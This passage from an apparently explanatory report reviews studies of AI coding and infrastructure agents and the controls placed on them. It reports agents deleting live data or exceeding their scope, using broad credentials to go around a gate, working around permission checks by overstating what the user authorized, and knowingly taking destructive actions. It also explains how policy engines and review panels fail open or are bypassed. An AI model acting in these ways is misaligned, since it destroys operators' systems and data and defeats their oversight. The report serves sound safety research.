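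The experiments used five pairings of model and agent software. Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 each ran in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini also ran in OpenAI's Codex tool.

### A named target and a named danger

The table compares the two extremes of each feature, averaged over the other wordings and pooled across the five pairings. The last three columns cover only the runs where the agent acted. Wrong target and exceeded scope overlap because the agent can make both errors in one run.

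| Change in the request | Agent acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: unique name to vaguest | 70.9% to 59.5% | 67.9% to 8.6% | 9.6% to 75.1% | 31.4% to 87.0% |
| Intent: fully stated to vaguest | 72.3% to 58.5% | 50.9% to 29.4% | 31.9% to 50.4% | 47.3% to 66.3% |
| Blast radius: contained to shared or production | 65.5% to 64.0% | 42.4% to 43.0% | 37.3% to 37.6% | 54.9% to 54.3% |

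Some of the fall in safe success from 67.9% to 8.6% is unavoidable. If four pods fit "the bad worker pod" and nothing in the system shows which one the user means, an agent that picks one will be wrong three times out of four, however well it reasons. But the agents could have asked, and they acted on 59.5% of the vaguest requests. Multiplying the columns gives the outcomes over all requests, including those where the agent did not act. Between the unique target and the vaguest one, safe successes fell from 48% of requests to 5%, and violations rose from 23% to 54%.

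Even when the request named the target, 31.4% of the runs in which the agent acted exceeded their scope, so a precise request can't be the only safeguard. Gao and colleagues found examples of this kind of error in their InfraBench logs. One agent deleted the live data of a replica in Cassandra, a database that keeps copies on several machines, and another wiped a machine to force it to rejoin the group after a network fault. In both cases the target was part of the system under repair. The agent needed to know whether the other copies were complete, because wiping one is recoverable only if they are.

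In UnderSpecBench, agents violated at least one boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but that share is 27.0–46.3%. Which pairing of model and tool looks worst depends on the measure. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped in 46.3% of all its runs, more than any other, because it acted 83% of the time. Among acted runs, its rate was 55.8%, which ties for the lowest. Codex-5.1-mini in the Codex tool had the highest rate among acted runs but overstepped in only 32.6% of all runs. A company needs the rate over all runs to estimate how much damage to expect from a batch of vague requests, and the rate among acted runs to judge whether to trust an agent's decision to act.

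### Shared controls and clarifying questions

Agents also exceeded their scope much more often on some kinds of systems than on others. Ji and colleagues sorted the 69 jobs into nine groups. In seven of them, which cover areas such as code repositories and build files, agents exceeded their scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Safe success rates in these two groups were 16.6% and 12.6%, compared with 24% to 35% in the others.

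Their explanation is that the two worst groups run through a *control plane*, a shared mechanism such as traffic routing or quotas through which one change affects many services. Suppose a user asks the agent to silence a noisy alert from a test system. If one alert rule covers both test and production, the agent can silence the alert the user named by editing that rule, but this also silences the alert for production. A map of what each control affects might prevent this, but a map of calls between services would not, because no service calls the alert rule.

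The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weaker than the others in the benchmark. Ji and colleagues could change the wording while keeping the job the same, but changing the type of system also meant changing the job. Jobs on shared controls may be harder in other ways, or their smallest sufficient change may be less obvious. The infrastructure group is also small, with seven jobs according to the paper's task list but three according to the discussion of limitations.

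When a target is unclear, the agent's best response is usually to ask. How often agents asked depended mainly on the model. Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. The software running the model also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex tool but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that agents ask more when the software has a dedicated tool for asking the user questions, but they didn't test this by adding or removing one. Outright refusals were rare everywhere, occurring in at most 2.5% of runs.

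Agents asked questions more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues reason that a missing target gives the agent something specific to ask ("which of these three pods?"), whereas a warning about danger doesn't point to any missing fact. But an infrastructure agent's work often starts with an alert, and there may be nobody to answer its questions, so the alert has to include the details a well-written request would. If the shop's alert gives only the name "inventory-db", which fits both the production and the staging copy, the target is ambiguous. Adding the environment and the resource's unique identifier to the alert template is a small change, and UnderSpecBench suggests it would help more than adding the word "critical".

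### Why the warning may have had so little effect

The warning was weak and some of the apparent indifference was reasonable, so the 65.5% and 64.0% don't show that telling agents about blast radius is pointless.

The warning consisted only of words in the request. Ji and colleagues deliberately kept the environment identical, so an agent that investigated a supposedly shared production cluster would find the same names, files and services as in the contained version. It had no dependency graph, criticality ratings or record of who else used the system. In a real company, there would usually be evidence that a cluster serves live customers, such as traffic or tags. An agent might respond differently to that evidence, but the benchmark can't test this.

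An action also isn't forbidden just because the system is labelled as production. If a user asks for the deletion of one clearly named crashing pod in production, an experienced engineer would often just delete it. In UnderSpecBench, too, the correct action is the same in both settings, so an agent that grew more cautious would have fewer safe successes. It would be worrying if an agent kept guessing at a vague target after learning that the system is in production. The published rates don't show how often this happens, because the blast-radius figures average over clear and vague targets.

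The pooled figures also obscure differences between pairings. They count every run equally, which gives extra weight to DeepSeek-v4, whose action rate hardly changed (83.1% and 83.0%). In three of the other four pairings, agents acted less often in the shared or production setting, by 3 to 5 percentage points. Haiku in Claude Code asked questions in 47.1% of runs in the shared or production setting, against 42.0% in the contained setting. Ji and colleagues call this flat, but there is a small difference.

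Another part of the data may show an even stronger reaction to danger. Between the second and third levels of intent, Haiku in Claude Code went from acting in 57.8% of runs to 34.2%, and from asking in 33.9% to 63.1%. But the vaguer levels both remove information about what the user wants and add cues that suggest a production system, so these results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

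Another limit is that Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and all three models tested are well behind the best available in late 2026. Ji and colleagues also leave ambiguity about time and policy to future work, so the benchmark doesn't cover change freezes or sales. The only freeze mentioned by name is in "unfreeze-dev-release", one of the 69 jobs, where the agent is supposed to lift it.

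The experiment shows only that telling these models the stakes were high did not substitute for clearly stating what to change. An organisation that relies on the words "be careful, this is production" in its prompts has little reason to expect them to help much.

### Richer context in other kinds of work

*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) changed far more of what the agent read and used larger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents handled customer support, healthcare claims and the drafting of legal contracts. Bousetouane kept the model fixed in each setting and tested three versions of the context. The poor version had a vague role, little guidance on tools and few reference documents. The structured version had a clear role, properly described tools and a body of reference material. The hardened version kept all of this and added rules about when to refuse, escalate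 or confirm before changing something. There were 300 conversations of 25 turns each, in which the test software put adversarial pressure on the agent.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the safety score rose from 3.15 with the poor context to 4.95 with the structured one, and critical failures fell from 4.11 to 1.33 per conversation. Adding guardrails brought no further gain, with a safety score of 4.80 and 1.56 critical failures. Bousetouane suggests that stricter rules made the agents more conservative, so they completed fewer tasks. That could explain a lower completion score, but it is hard to see why caution would lower the safety score. The results have no margins of error, so the last two versions most likely performed about the same.

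The result is encouraging for context injection, since only the text changed and serious failures fell by two thirds. But the poor version was so poor that it didn't clearly describe the agent's own tools, and the gain came from fixing that. An infrastructure agent that understands its tools perfectly but doesn't know about the sale has a different problem. The structured version also changed several things at once, so the study can't show which of them helped. Although the structured version was supposed to contain no explicit safety hardening, it scored 7.0 for guardrail coverage, against 2.7 for the poor version.

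The scoring is another reason for caution, because language models scored both the context and the agent's behaviour, and no software checked for damage to a real system. In a side experiment on writing a policy document, the score for avoiding invented claims rose from 2.0 to 10.0, although an automatic detector found no unsupported claims in any version, so one of the two measures must have missed something. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which develops the open-source scoring software, and the paper's conclusion that companies should measure context before testing behaviour favours such a product. The large first gain, from poor to structured context, is still believable, but its exact size shouldn't be relied on much.

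### A rule in view and a rule lost

A change freeze is a rule, not a danger warning or a set of reference documents. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) is the closest published test of giving an agent a rule or withholding it. An agent works through a session and then receives a request that a company rule forbids. Two of the nine rules resemble those of an infrastructure team. One allows database commands only in a particular cloud region, and the other forbids dropping anything from a production database. Software checks the agent's final command for the forbidden effect.

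Without the rule, seven models took the forbidden action in 47% of runs. With the rule in view, they never took it in 189 runs. This effect is much larger than any the danger warning had in UnderSpecBench, which suggests writing operational context as explicit instructions, such as "do not restart this database before midnight", rather than notes like "this database is critical", which leave the agent to work out what follows. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different models and tasks. Chen's rules also matched the forbidden requests directly. At the shop, a freeze notice might read only "no production changes until Monday", and the agent would have to recognize that a restart counts as a change and that this copy of the database is the production one.

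Chen focused on *compaction*, the replacement of the older part of a long session with a summary. After a single compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs. They broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary still contained it, and in 38% of the 315 where the summary omitted it. The increase was concentrated in rules that only a particular company would have. Violations of the region rule rose by 33 percentage points, but violations of the production-database rule rose by only 14, probably because models tend to avoid dropping a production database even without instructions. A freeze is closer to the region rule, since a restart doesn't look wrong in itself.

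The test used deliberately tight summaries, which exaggerates the loss. With a budget of 300 words instead of 15, the rule survived 88% of the time instead of 23%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%. In a smaller test with three models, the effect also depended on where the rule came from. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many programs exclude from compaction. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it came from stored memory and 33 when it came from tool output. An agent that looks up the freeze calendar once at the start of a shift receives the answer as tool output, so compaction may remove it before the agent needs it.

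*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with an agent that cleaned up an email inbox. The user asked for suggestions about what to delete and added, "don't act until I tell you to." Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions. After compaction, when the user prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary omitted the instruction.

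Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number from 30 to 13. A summary can also misstate the task, not just omit a rule. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional email, when the user had asked only for suggestions, so a later reminder would have conflicted with a plan that already treated deletion as permitted. The experiment used one fairly small open model, gpt-oss-120b, and stronger models may handle this conflict better. The result still supports the earlier doubt about whether restating an instruction before every action is enough.

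Larger models also lose rules when they summarize, though at very different rates. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, even though the summary instructions explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Since each summary builds on the one before, a rule missing from one is usually missing from later ones too.

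Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. The difference makes sense because an agent can often recover the first kind from the half-finished program, but nothing in the program records that the user said not to touch a certain file. A freeze declared in conversation can be lost in the same way, whether or not this played any part in the Replit deletion, but an agent can look up a freeze stored in a calendar.

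Lost rules don't explain every violation. In the programming task, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context. Salle and colleagues point out that breaking a rule may instead lead to its loss, since an agent in the middle of a forbidden action has little reason to copy the rule into its summary. Length alone may also weaken a rule that is still present. *Governance Decay* argues against this because one model followed its rule throughout an uncompressed session of 5,900 tokens (word fragments), but the sessions that Salle and colleagues studied ran to hundreds of thousands. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent that was debugging a web application and concluded that prohibitions fade over a long session while instructions to do something hold up.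 Many of its rules concerned formatting, such as a ban on the word "however", so a ban on restarts might not fade in the same way.

Chen fixed the compaction problem by keeping the rules outside the summary and putting them back after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens, and violations returned to zero. Wang and colleagues similarly used a program to pick out the user's constraints and store them separately. More than 90% of the constraints then survived, compared with 17% with ordinary summaries. For an organisation that uses context injection, this is probably the easiest improvement to make. However, it protects only the rules that someone has identified as rules, and it can't update them if the sale is extended.

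### What developers report about newer models

Newer models appear to take fewer destructive actions, which would reduce the need for some of these measures. Developers report such results in system cards, which describe the testing of a new model. In Anthropic's test of destructive actions in production, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2%, and Mythos Preview 0.8%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card. Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's data in April 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, but gives no figures.

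The fall from 25.0% to 0.8% is large enough that results from older models, including those in UnderSpecBench, may considerably overstate the danger of current ones. Anthropic was testing its own models, so the results are not independent, but it used the same test for all three, which makes the trend more informative than any single rate. It is less clear how far the trend carries over to live systems. Deleting a database is recognizably destructive almost anywhere, while restarting one is routine and harmful here only because of the sale. A model can become very good at avoiding the first kind of action without getting any better at avoiding the second.

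The system card also reports a test of whether models notice missing information. Anthropic gave its models 500 prompts with something missing, such as an attachment that the user mentioned but never sent, and checked whether they asked for it or made something up. Mythos Preview made things up less often than the earlier models in the comparison. An infrastructure agent should also ask for missing facts rather than invent them, but the test prompts contain signs that something is missing, while a request to restart a database doesn't reveal that a sale is under way.

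The evidence on giving agents rules is mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the model ignores explicit constraints less often than its predecessors, which should make a freeze notice more effective. But the model also accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does, so a message in an incident channel saying "release manager has approved this" might lead it to override the freeze. Anthropic's internal monitoring also found the model working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. This occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

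Missing information may not explain most harmful actions. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and studies of its internal activity indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive." If that interpretation is correct, giving the model another fact about the danger would not have helped in those cases. But methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect, and the finding doesn't show how common such cases are compared with mistakes about a target.

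### The trial nobody has published

None of these studies gave an infrastructure agent a dependency graph. No published trial appears to have given the same agent the same repair with and without a dependency graph, an environment label or a freeze notice, and compared the number of harmful actions. Such a trial would directly test both the practitioners' claim that lack of context is the main obstacle and the opposite claim that agents would ignore the context.

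The nearest result comes from office-style workflows. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) tested whether an agent can identify which of its earlier decisions need review after a fact changes. The agent used a graph linking decisions to the facts they rest on. With the full graph, GPT-6 Luna was right 88.3% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 70.8%. When the researchers removed about 30% of the links, both models' accuracy fell to zero. When the agent followed only direct links, not chains of links, both scored 9.2%. Adding false links left accuracy about the same, but GPT-6 Luna reviewed 9.53 decisions on average instead of 5.87.

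These results match what the blast-radius formulas predict for missing links and for searches that stop too early. The drop to exactly zero probably reflects the marking more than maps in general. The test used only 30 workflows per model and removed links by a fixed rule, so it may have removed the same essential link every time. An incomplete map of a company's services would presumably still help with the links it contains.

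For diagnosis, a more accurate map doesn't always help. *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?* (2026) trained small models to find the faulty service in a test application and gave some of them a graph of which services shared a machine. With complete data, every version found the fault at least 96% of the time, so the graph had almost no room to help. When the researchers hid all the data from the faulty service, a version that ignored the graph found it 10.4% of the time, and the version with the real graph never did. These were not language models and they took no actions, so the result is mainly a warning against assuming that a correct map must help. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's benchmark study on reliability work, describes a richer product that combines a live map with a graph of how faults produce symptoms. The product is built to infer causes from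 symptoms, but an agent about to restart a database needs to predict the effects of that action.

The missing trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could put the shop's slow database in a test system, keep the model and its permissions constant, and vary the context: none, an environment label, the dependency graph, a freeze notice, or all three. They would count harmful restarts and missed repairs under each condition, and include some runs in which the database really is about to collapse.

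The main difficulty is the number of runs needed. If 10% of repairs cause harm without the extra context and 5% with it, researchers need about 430 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, which is well within the scale of UnderSpecBench. But if the model fails only 0.8% of the time without the context, like Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, they need about 5,800 runs of each version to detect a drop by half. Trials on the best models will therefore need either a large budget or situations like the restart during a sale, where a sensible agent without the facts would usually do the wrong thing.

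## Rules enforced outside the model: policy-as-code

A freeze notice in a prompt can be lost when the context is summarized, and even if it remains, the model may not recognize that it covers a restart. Policy-as-code puts the rule in a separate program that checks every action before it runs and applies the rule the same way throughout a session. But the program can stop the shop's restart only if someone has written a suitable rule and other systems supply the right facts.

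### How a policy engine decides

A *policy engine* compares a request with a set of rules and returns a decision, which the gate acts on. The request includes the requester, the action, the resource and the context. In the shop, the agent requests a restart of the production inventory database, and the context includes the time and whether a freeze is in force.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose policy engine with its own rule language, Rego. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that OPA takes each request as structured data and doesn't depend on the system that sends it, so a company can use one engine for both its deployment pipeline and its agents' tool calls. A classic access policy in Rego has conditions about the user, the device and the resource but no field for the action, so it can't distinguish an agent that reads the inventory database from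 one that restarts it.

Cedar is an open-source language from AWS for writing permissions. Each rule either permits or forbids something. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine denies any request that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides all matching "permit" rules. The order of the rules doesn't matter. AWS has proved these properties with automated reasoning, so an engineer can add a rule that forbids changes during a freeze without worrying that an older permission will override it.

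Cedar returns only allow or deny, so escalation takes an extra step. With each denial, Cedar also returns a list of the rules that forbade the action. If those rules are labeled as waivable by a person, the gate can send the request to a person.

Rules also differ in how binding they are. *ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) lists three levels in Sentinel, a policy tool from the company that makes Terraform. An *advisory* rule reports a violation but lets the action run. A *soft-mandatory* rule blocks the action unless an authorized person overrides it, and a *hard-mandatory* rule allows no override. The sale freeze should be soft-mandatory so that someone can still approve an emergency restart.

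Advisory rules are a good way to try out a new restriction. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) recommends running a gate in "shadow mode" first, where it records its decisions without blocking anything, and then enforcing the clearest rules. If a rule stays advisory, however, it is just another form of context injection, because the agent can proceed despite the warning.

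### A freeze rule for the shop

In Cedar, the shop's engineers could write:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"InfraAgent",
  action in [Action::"Read", Action::"Restart"],
  resource
);

@id("sale-freeze")
@on_deny("escalate")
forbid (
  principal in Role::"InfraAgent",
  action == Action::"Restart",
  resource
)
when { resource.environment == "production" && context.freezeActive }
unless { context.approvalValid };
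```

The first rule lets the shop's agents read from or restart any resource. The second forbids restarts in production during a freeze unless someone has approved them. The "on_deny" label doesn't affect Cedar's decision, but the gate uses it afterwards.

During the sale, the agent first asks to list the database's open connections, which is a read. The first rule permits it, and the second doesn't apply because it covers only restarts. Cedar returns allow, so the freeze doesn't interfere with the diagnosis.

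At 3 p.m. the agent asks to restart the database. The first rule permits this too, but the second now forbids it because the database is in production, the freeze is on and nobody has approved the restart. Cedar returns deny, with "sale-freeze" as the reason. Because of that label, the gate sends the request to the duty engineer, ideally with a note that checkout depends on this database.

By 4 p.m. the database is close to failing, and the engineer approves an emergency restart. The approval system records the database, the action and an expiry time of 4:15. When the agent repeats its request, the gate finds this record and sets "approvalValid" to true. The first rule still applies but the second no longer does, so Cedar returns allow. If the agent then asks to restart the inventory service, the gate should set the value back to false, because the engineer approved only the database.

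The rule names restarts, so nobody has to work out whether a restart counts as a change. But an agent can also restart a service by scaling it down to zero copies and back up. Cedar would deny that for now, because no rule permits scaling. If the engineers later permit scaling, they will have to remember to add it to the freeze.

### Facts from trusted sources

The agent should choose the action and the target, but it shouldn't supply the facts that decide whether the action may run. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a guide to using Cedar with agents, explains that a rule can refer to both a tool's parameters and the caller's OAuth token, a digital pass that an identity system issues. The model writes the parameters, so they are only as reliable as the model. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging. If so, it would have entered "staging"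 as the environment, and a rule that relied on that parameter would have allowed the deletion.

| Fact | Trusted source | If the source gives no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | Identity system | Deny |
| Action and target | The exact command that the gate will run | Escalate |
| Environment | Cloud provider's record of the resource | Treat as production |
| Freeze | Change calendar | Use a recent copy, otherwise escalate |
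| Approval | Approval system | Treat as not approved |

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues require a specific type of evidence, so an agent can't replace an approved change record with several weaker documents. For example, chat messages that read "release manager has approved this" don't count as an approval record, however many the agent quotes.

The freeze rule above fails if the database has no environment tag, which is why the last column of the table matters. Without the tag, Cedar can't evaluate the rule's condition and reports an error. According to Cedar's security guide, the engine then ignores that rule and decides with the rest. The rule that permits restarts still applies, so Cedar allows the restart. An untagged production database would therefore be easier to restart during the sale than a correctly tagged one.

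The engineers can fix this by reversing the test, so that the freeze covers every resource that the records don't identify as staging. They can also have the gate refuse any "allow" that comes with an error, or catch missing tags earlier. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) includes an example Rego rule that flags any new AWS virtual machine whose Terraform plan lacks an "Env" tag. The rule won't catch a machine that someone creates by hand.

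Open Policy Agent (OPA) has a similar problem. When a rule refers to a missing field, its result is undefined rather than true or false. For rules that grant permission, OPA's documentation recommends setting the default to false, so that missing data leads to a refusal. But an undefined denial rule blocks nothing, so missing data can let a request through. In one example from OPA's policy language documentation, a denial rule uses an older formatting function to put the username in its error message. If the username is missing, the rule produces neither the message nor the denial.

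A calendar outage can disable the freeze in the same way. If the gate leaves "freezeActive" out of the request, the rule raises an error and Cedar skips it. If the gate fills in "false", the rule runs normally but doesn't match. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues send a request to a person when evidence is missing or no rule covers the action. That is a sensible default, but the incident the agent is trying to repair may also have taken down the calendar, and then every repair would wait for a person. Companies usually set freeze dates well in advance, so an hour-old copy of the calendar is almost always good enough.

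### What a block guarantees

If every route to the database passes through the gate, the gate will stop any action its rules forbid, even if the model has forgotten or misunderstood something. But the guarantee fails if there is another route. An agent that finds a password with broad permissions in a file, as the PocketOS agent did, can send its command straight to the hosting company.

A gate that can't be bypassed still enforces its rules as written, even when they are incomplete, outdated or wrong. Prisma's check covered "migrate reset", but an agent wiped a live database with "migrate diff". If the marketing team extends the sale to 2 a.m. and nobody updates the calendar, the engine will allow a restart at five past midnight. And a freeze with no exception for emergencies would block a repair that could save the sale.

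*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a thorough attempt to close the other routes. The agent can't send commands to the cloud. Instead, it submits a proposal, such as terminating a virtual machine. The system then looks up what depends on the machine in AWS Config, AWS's record of a customer's resources, and checks current traffic. Cedar rules approve, reject or escalate the proposal. If it is approved, the system creates a temporary credential that works only for that action on that resource. The agent therefore has no permanent role that could turn out to be too broad, the problem Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage.

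One of the sample rules protects recent edits by people. It comes from a test application that tracks whether businesses are open or closed, and it stops an agent from changing a business's status if the owner updated it in the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The rule blocks a change only when both conditions hold, so an agent with a score of 0.85 could overwrite a change the owner made ten seconds ago.

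Without the trust exception, a similar rule could help the shop when an engineer is converting the stock table and the agent can't see why the database is slow. But a fixed hour won't match the length of most conversions. If it starts with the engineer's command, it ends before a 70-minute conversion does and continues for 50 minutes after a ten-minute one. A record of work in progress, which the engineer opens and closes, would be more accurate if engineers remembered to use it.

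He and Yu tested OpenKedge in simulations, where it rejected proposals to terminate a machine that other services were using and to cut capacity during peak traffic. Evaluating the rules took 11 milliseconds on average, so speed is no obstacle. But He and Yu set up the scenarios themselves, and they describe no case in which the crucial dependency was missing from AWS Config. They also prove that every change to the system comes from an approved proposal and that no two changes conflict. They call this theorem "End-to-End Mutation Correctness", but "correctness" here means only that the change followed the rules. He and Yu acknowledge that people have to write those rules by hand and foresee what they should cover.

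### Who writes the rules

Companies already use policy engines, but mostly for purposes other than running infrastructure. Foalem and colleagues studied 399 public GitHub projects that use at least one of nine policy tools. OPA appeared in 29% of the projects and Cedar in 4%. Only 17% of the projects were for running infrastructure, while 37% were documentation, tutorials or demonstrations.

Foalem and colleagues had a language model classify 373 sampled policy files by purpose, then reviewed its labels. Security accounted for 65.4% and compliance for 21.3%. Typical rules limit who may reach a resource or reject an unsafe configuration. None of their subcategories covers freezes or busy periods, though a small group about deployment conditions may include a few such rules. Companies have little reason to publish their freeze rules, so private use may differ. The study measured how people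 use these tools but did not test whether the rules prevent outages.

A freeze rule is short, but a large organisation may have hundreds of pages of operating procedures to translate into code. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes an attempt to automate this translation. The system takes an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and the organisation's written policy as input. A program first uses the tool descriptions to derive a schema, which lists the fields that rules may use. A language model (Gemini 3 Pro) then drafts rules in Cedar. Cedar's software checks the drafts for invalid syntax, unknown fields, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect, and a second language model judges whether they match the meaning of the original text. The drafting model revises the rules until they pass.

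Mondl and colleagues tested the system on agents that handle medical records, using an 88-rule policy that other researchers had written for the purpose. Those researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded sessions through their Cedar rules, some with ordinary tasks and some with prompts designed to make the agent break the policy. Among sessions in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record, Cedar blocked all 99 adversarial ones, but it also blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary ones.

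Mondl and colleagues interpret the high block rates as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. But a rule that banned all writing would have scored slightly higher on these sessions. Many of the blocks occurred because the policy requires the user to confirm every write and the recorded agents often hadn't asked. A live agent could ask for confirmation after a block and try again, but a replay can't show whether it would. The experiment therefore measures how much the rules forbid, but not whether an agent can still do its job under them. Mondl and colleagues warn that overly strict rules lead developers to switch the protection off.

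The published rules also show how translation can introduce errors. Two rules check for the same confirmation, but one blocks a write unless the confirmation field is true, while the other blocks it only if the field is false. If the field is missing, only the first rule blocks the write. The set also starts with a rule that permits everything, which removes Cedar's protection against actions that nobody anticipated. Some of the facts the rules rely on are weak as well. The software decides whether a user asked for something urgently by searching the user's messages for words such as "rush" and "asap". Cedar evaluates the resulting rule consistently, but its decision is only as accurate as the keyword search.

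Romeo and colleagues had models write Rego rules for Terraform plans. Without tools, GPT-4o and a smaller open model produced no valid rule for any of five prompts. With documentation and a checker, GPT-4o succeeded on all five and the smaller model on four. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on all five even without help. These models date from 2025, so valid syntax is probably no longer the main difficulty. A human expert still had to check whether the rules meant what the user intended, which isn't easy. In an illustrative example from the paper, the user wants to allow only virtual machines with four processor cores. The generated rule denies any machine whose core count isn't four, but if a definition omits the processor settings, the rule is undefined and the machine passes.

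Rules can also be too cautious. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared several systems on 150 constructed cases about public administration, IT operations and data, which two people had judged independently. The policy engines OPA and Cedar never allowed an action that the judges would have stopped, but they sent a reviewer 30 of the 80 actions that the judges would have allowed. This happened because Mohsenzadegan and colleagues had written the same overcautious policy for both engines. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, made only four errors, none of which allowed an action that should have been stopped. Unnecessary reviews take time, and an engineer who approves harmless requests all day will probably read the dangerous one less carefully.

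### Questions of intent

He and Yu themselves raise the most serious objection to fixed rules in a second paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026). It describes an agent whose job is to keep a database's disks less than 80% full. The agent finds a backup volume at 95% and notices a directory called "/backups/active/". It takes "active" to mean backups that are still being made and deletes the files, which are the only copies from which the company could restore its data. The agent has permission to run the command, and the command matches no forbidden pattern. He and Yu argue that a policy engine can't work out whether the deletion is safe, because that depends on what the files are for and whether other backups exist.

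The objection is partly right. A policy engine can't interpret a directory's name, but the backup system could supply the number of other restorable copies, and a fixed rule could require at least one. He and Yu's sample proposal for a similar cleanup includes such a check, requiring that at least one backup volume exist. But deleting every file in a volume leaves the volume in place, so the check would pass even after the agent had destroyed the last usable backup. The rule's author has to anticipate the need for a check and choose the right fact to test, which is harder than expressing the check as a fixed rule.

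He and Yu's remedy is to add a panel of language models between the fixed rules and the gate. The agent submits its proposed change along with the logs and measurements that led to it. Two, four or seven models from different families then review the proposal in different roles, such as database administrator or backup reviewer. None of them can change anything. Each votes, and the system weights each vote by the reviewer's past accuracy. Riskier changes need more support, and reviewers in some critical roles can veto a change. The gate still checks for a freeze before it runs anything.

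The number of reviewers depends on a risk score:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₀)(1 − *ηU*), where *R*₀ = max(*B* · *P*, *γI*, *λD*)

*B* is the blast radius, *P* the level of privilege the action needs, *I* its irreversibility, *D* the sensitivity of the data and *U* the uncertainty caused by old or missing evidence. All of these lie between 0 and 1, as do the weights *γ*, *λ* and *η*, which the operator sets. Because *R*₀ takes the largest of the three terms, a permanent deletion can score high even if its blast radius is zero, whereas multiplying blast radius by irreversibility would give zero. Old or missing evidence also raises the score. If *R*₀ is 0.2, *U* is 0.5 and *η* is 1, the score rises to 0.6.

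He and Yu tested the panel five times on each of 370 invented changes to databases, access rights and Kubernetes clusters. Of these changes, 120 were unsafe.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed OPA rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent, checking its own plan | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

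The mixed panel's result works out to about two mistakes in 600 trials. The median review took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk, and a high-risk review cost about eight cents. This delay and expense are trivial compared with losing a company's backups.

The comparison with OPA is much less informative than it looks, because the OPA rules received only the structured request, while the panel also received the evidence and the relevant system state. He and Yu labeled each change safe or unsafe by applying fixed tests to that full information, then checked the labels by hand. A policy engine with the same facts and tests could therefore have scored almost perfectly. They left out another 30 changes as too ambiguous to label, although judgment about intent should matter most in those cases. The OPA figure of 34.7% is also odd, because fixed rules should give the same answer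 in all five runs, and no whole number of the 120 unsafe changes comes to that percentage.

The experiment is evidence that an agent shouldn't be the only reviewer of its own plan, but it's less clear how much of the improvement comes from mixing model families, because the single-model panel used a small model while the mixed panel included two of the strongest available. Mixing helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. When He and Yu simulated reviewers whose errors coincided completely, the panel approved 8.4% of the unsafe changes. Real reviewers could fail together if they all read the same log entry and it was misleading or contained instructions planted by an attacker.

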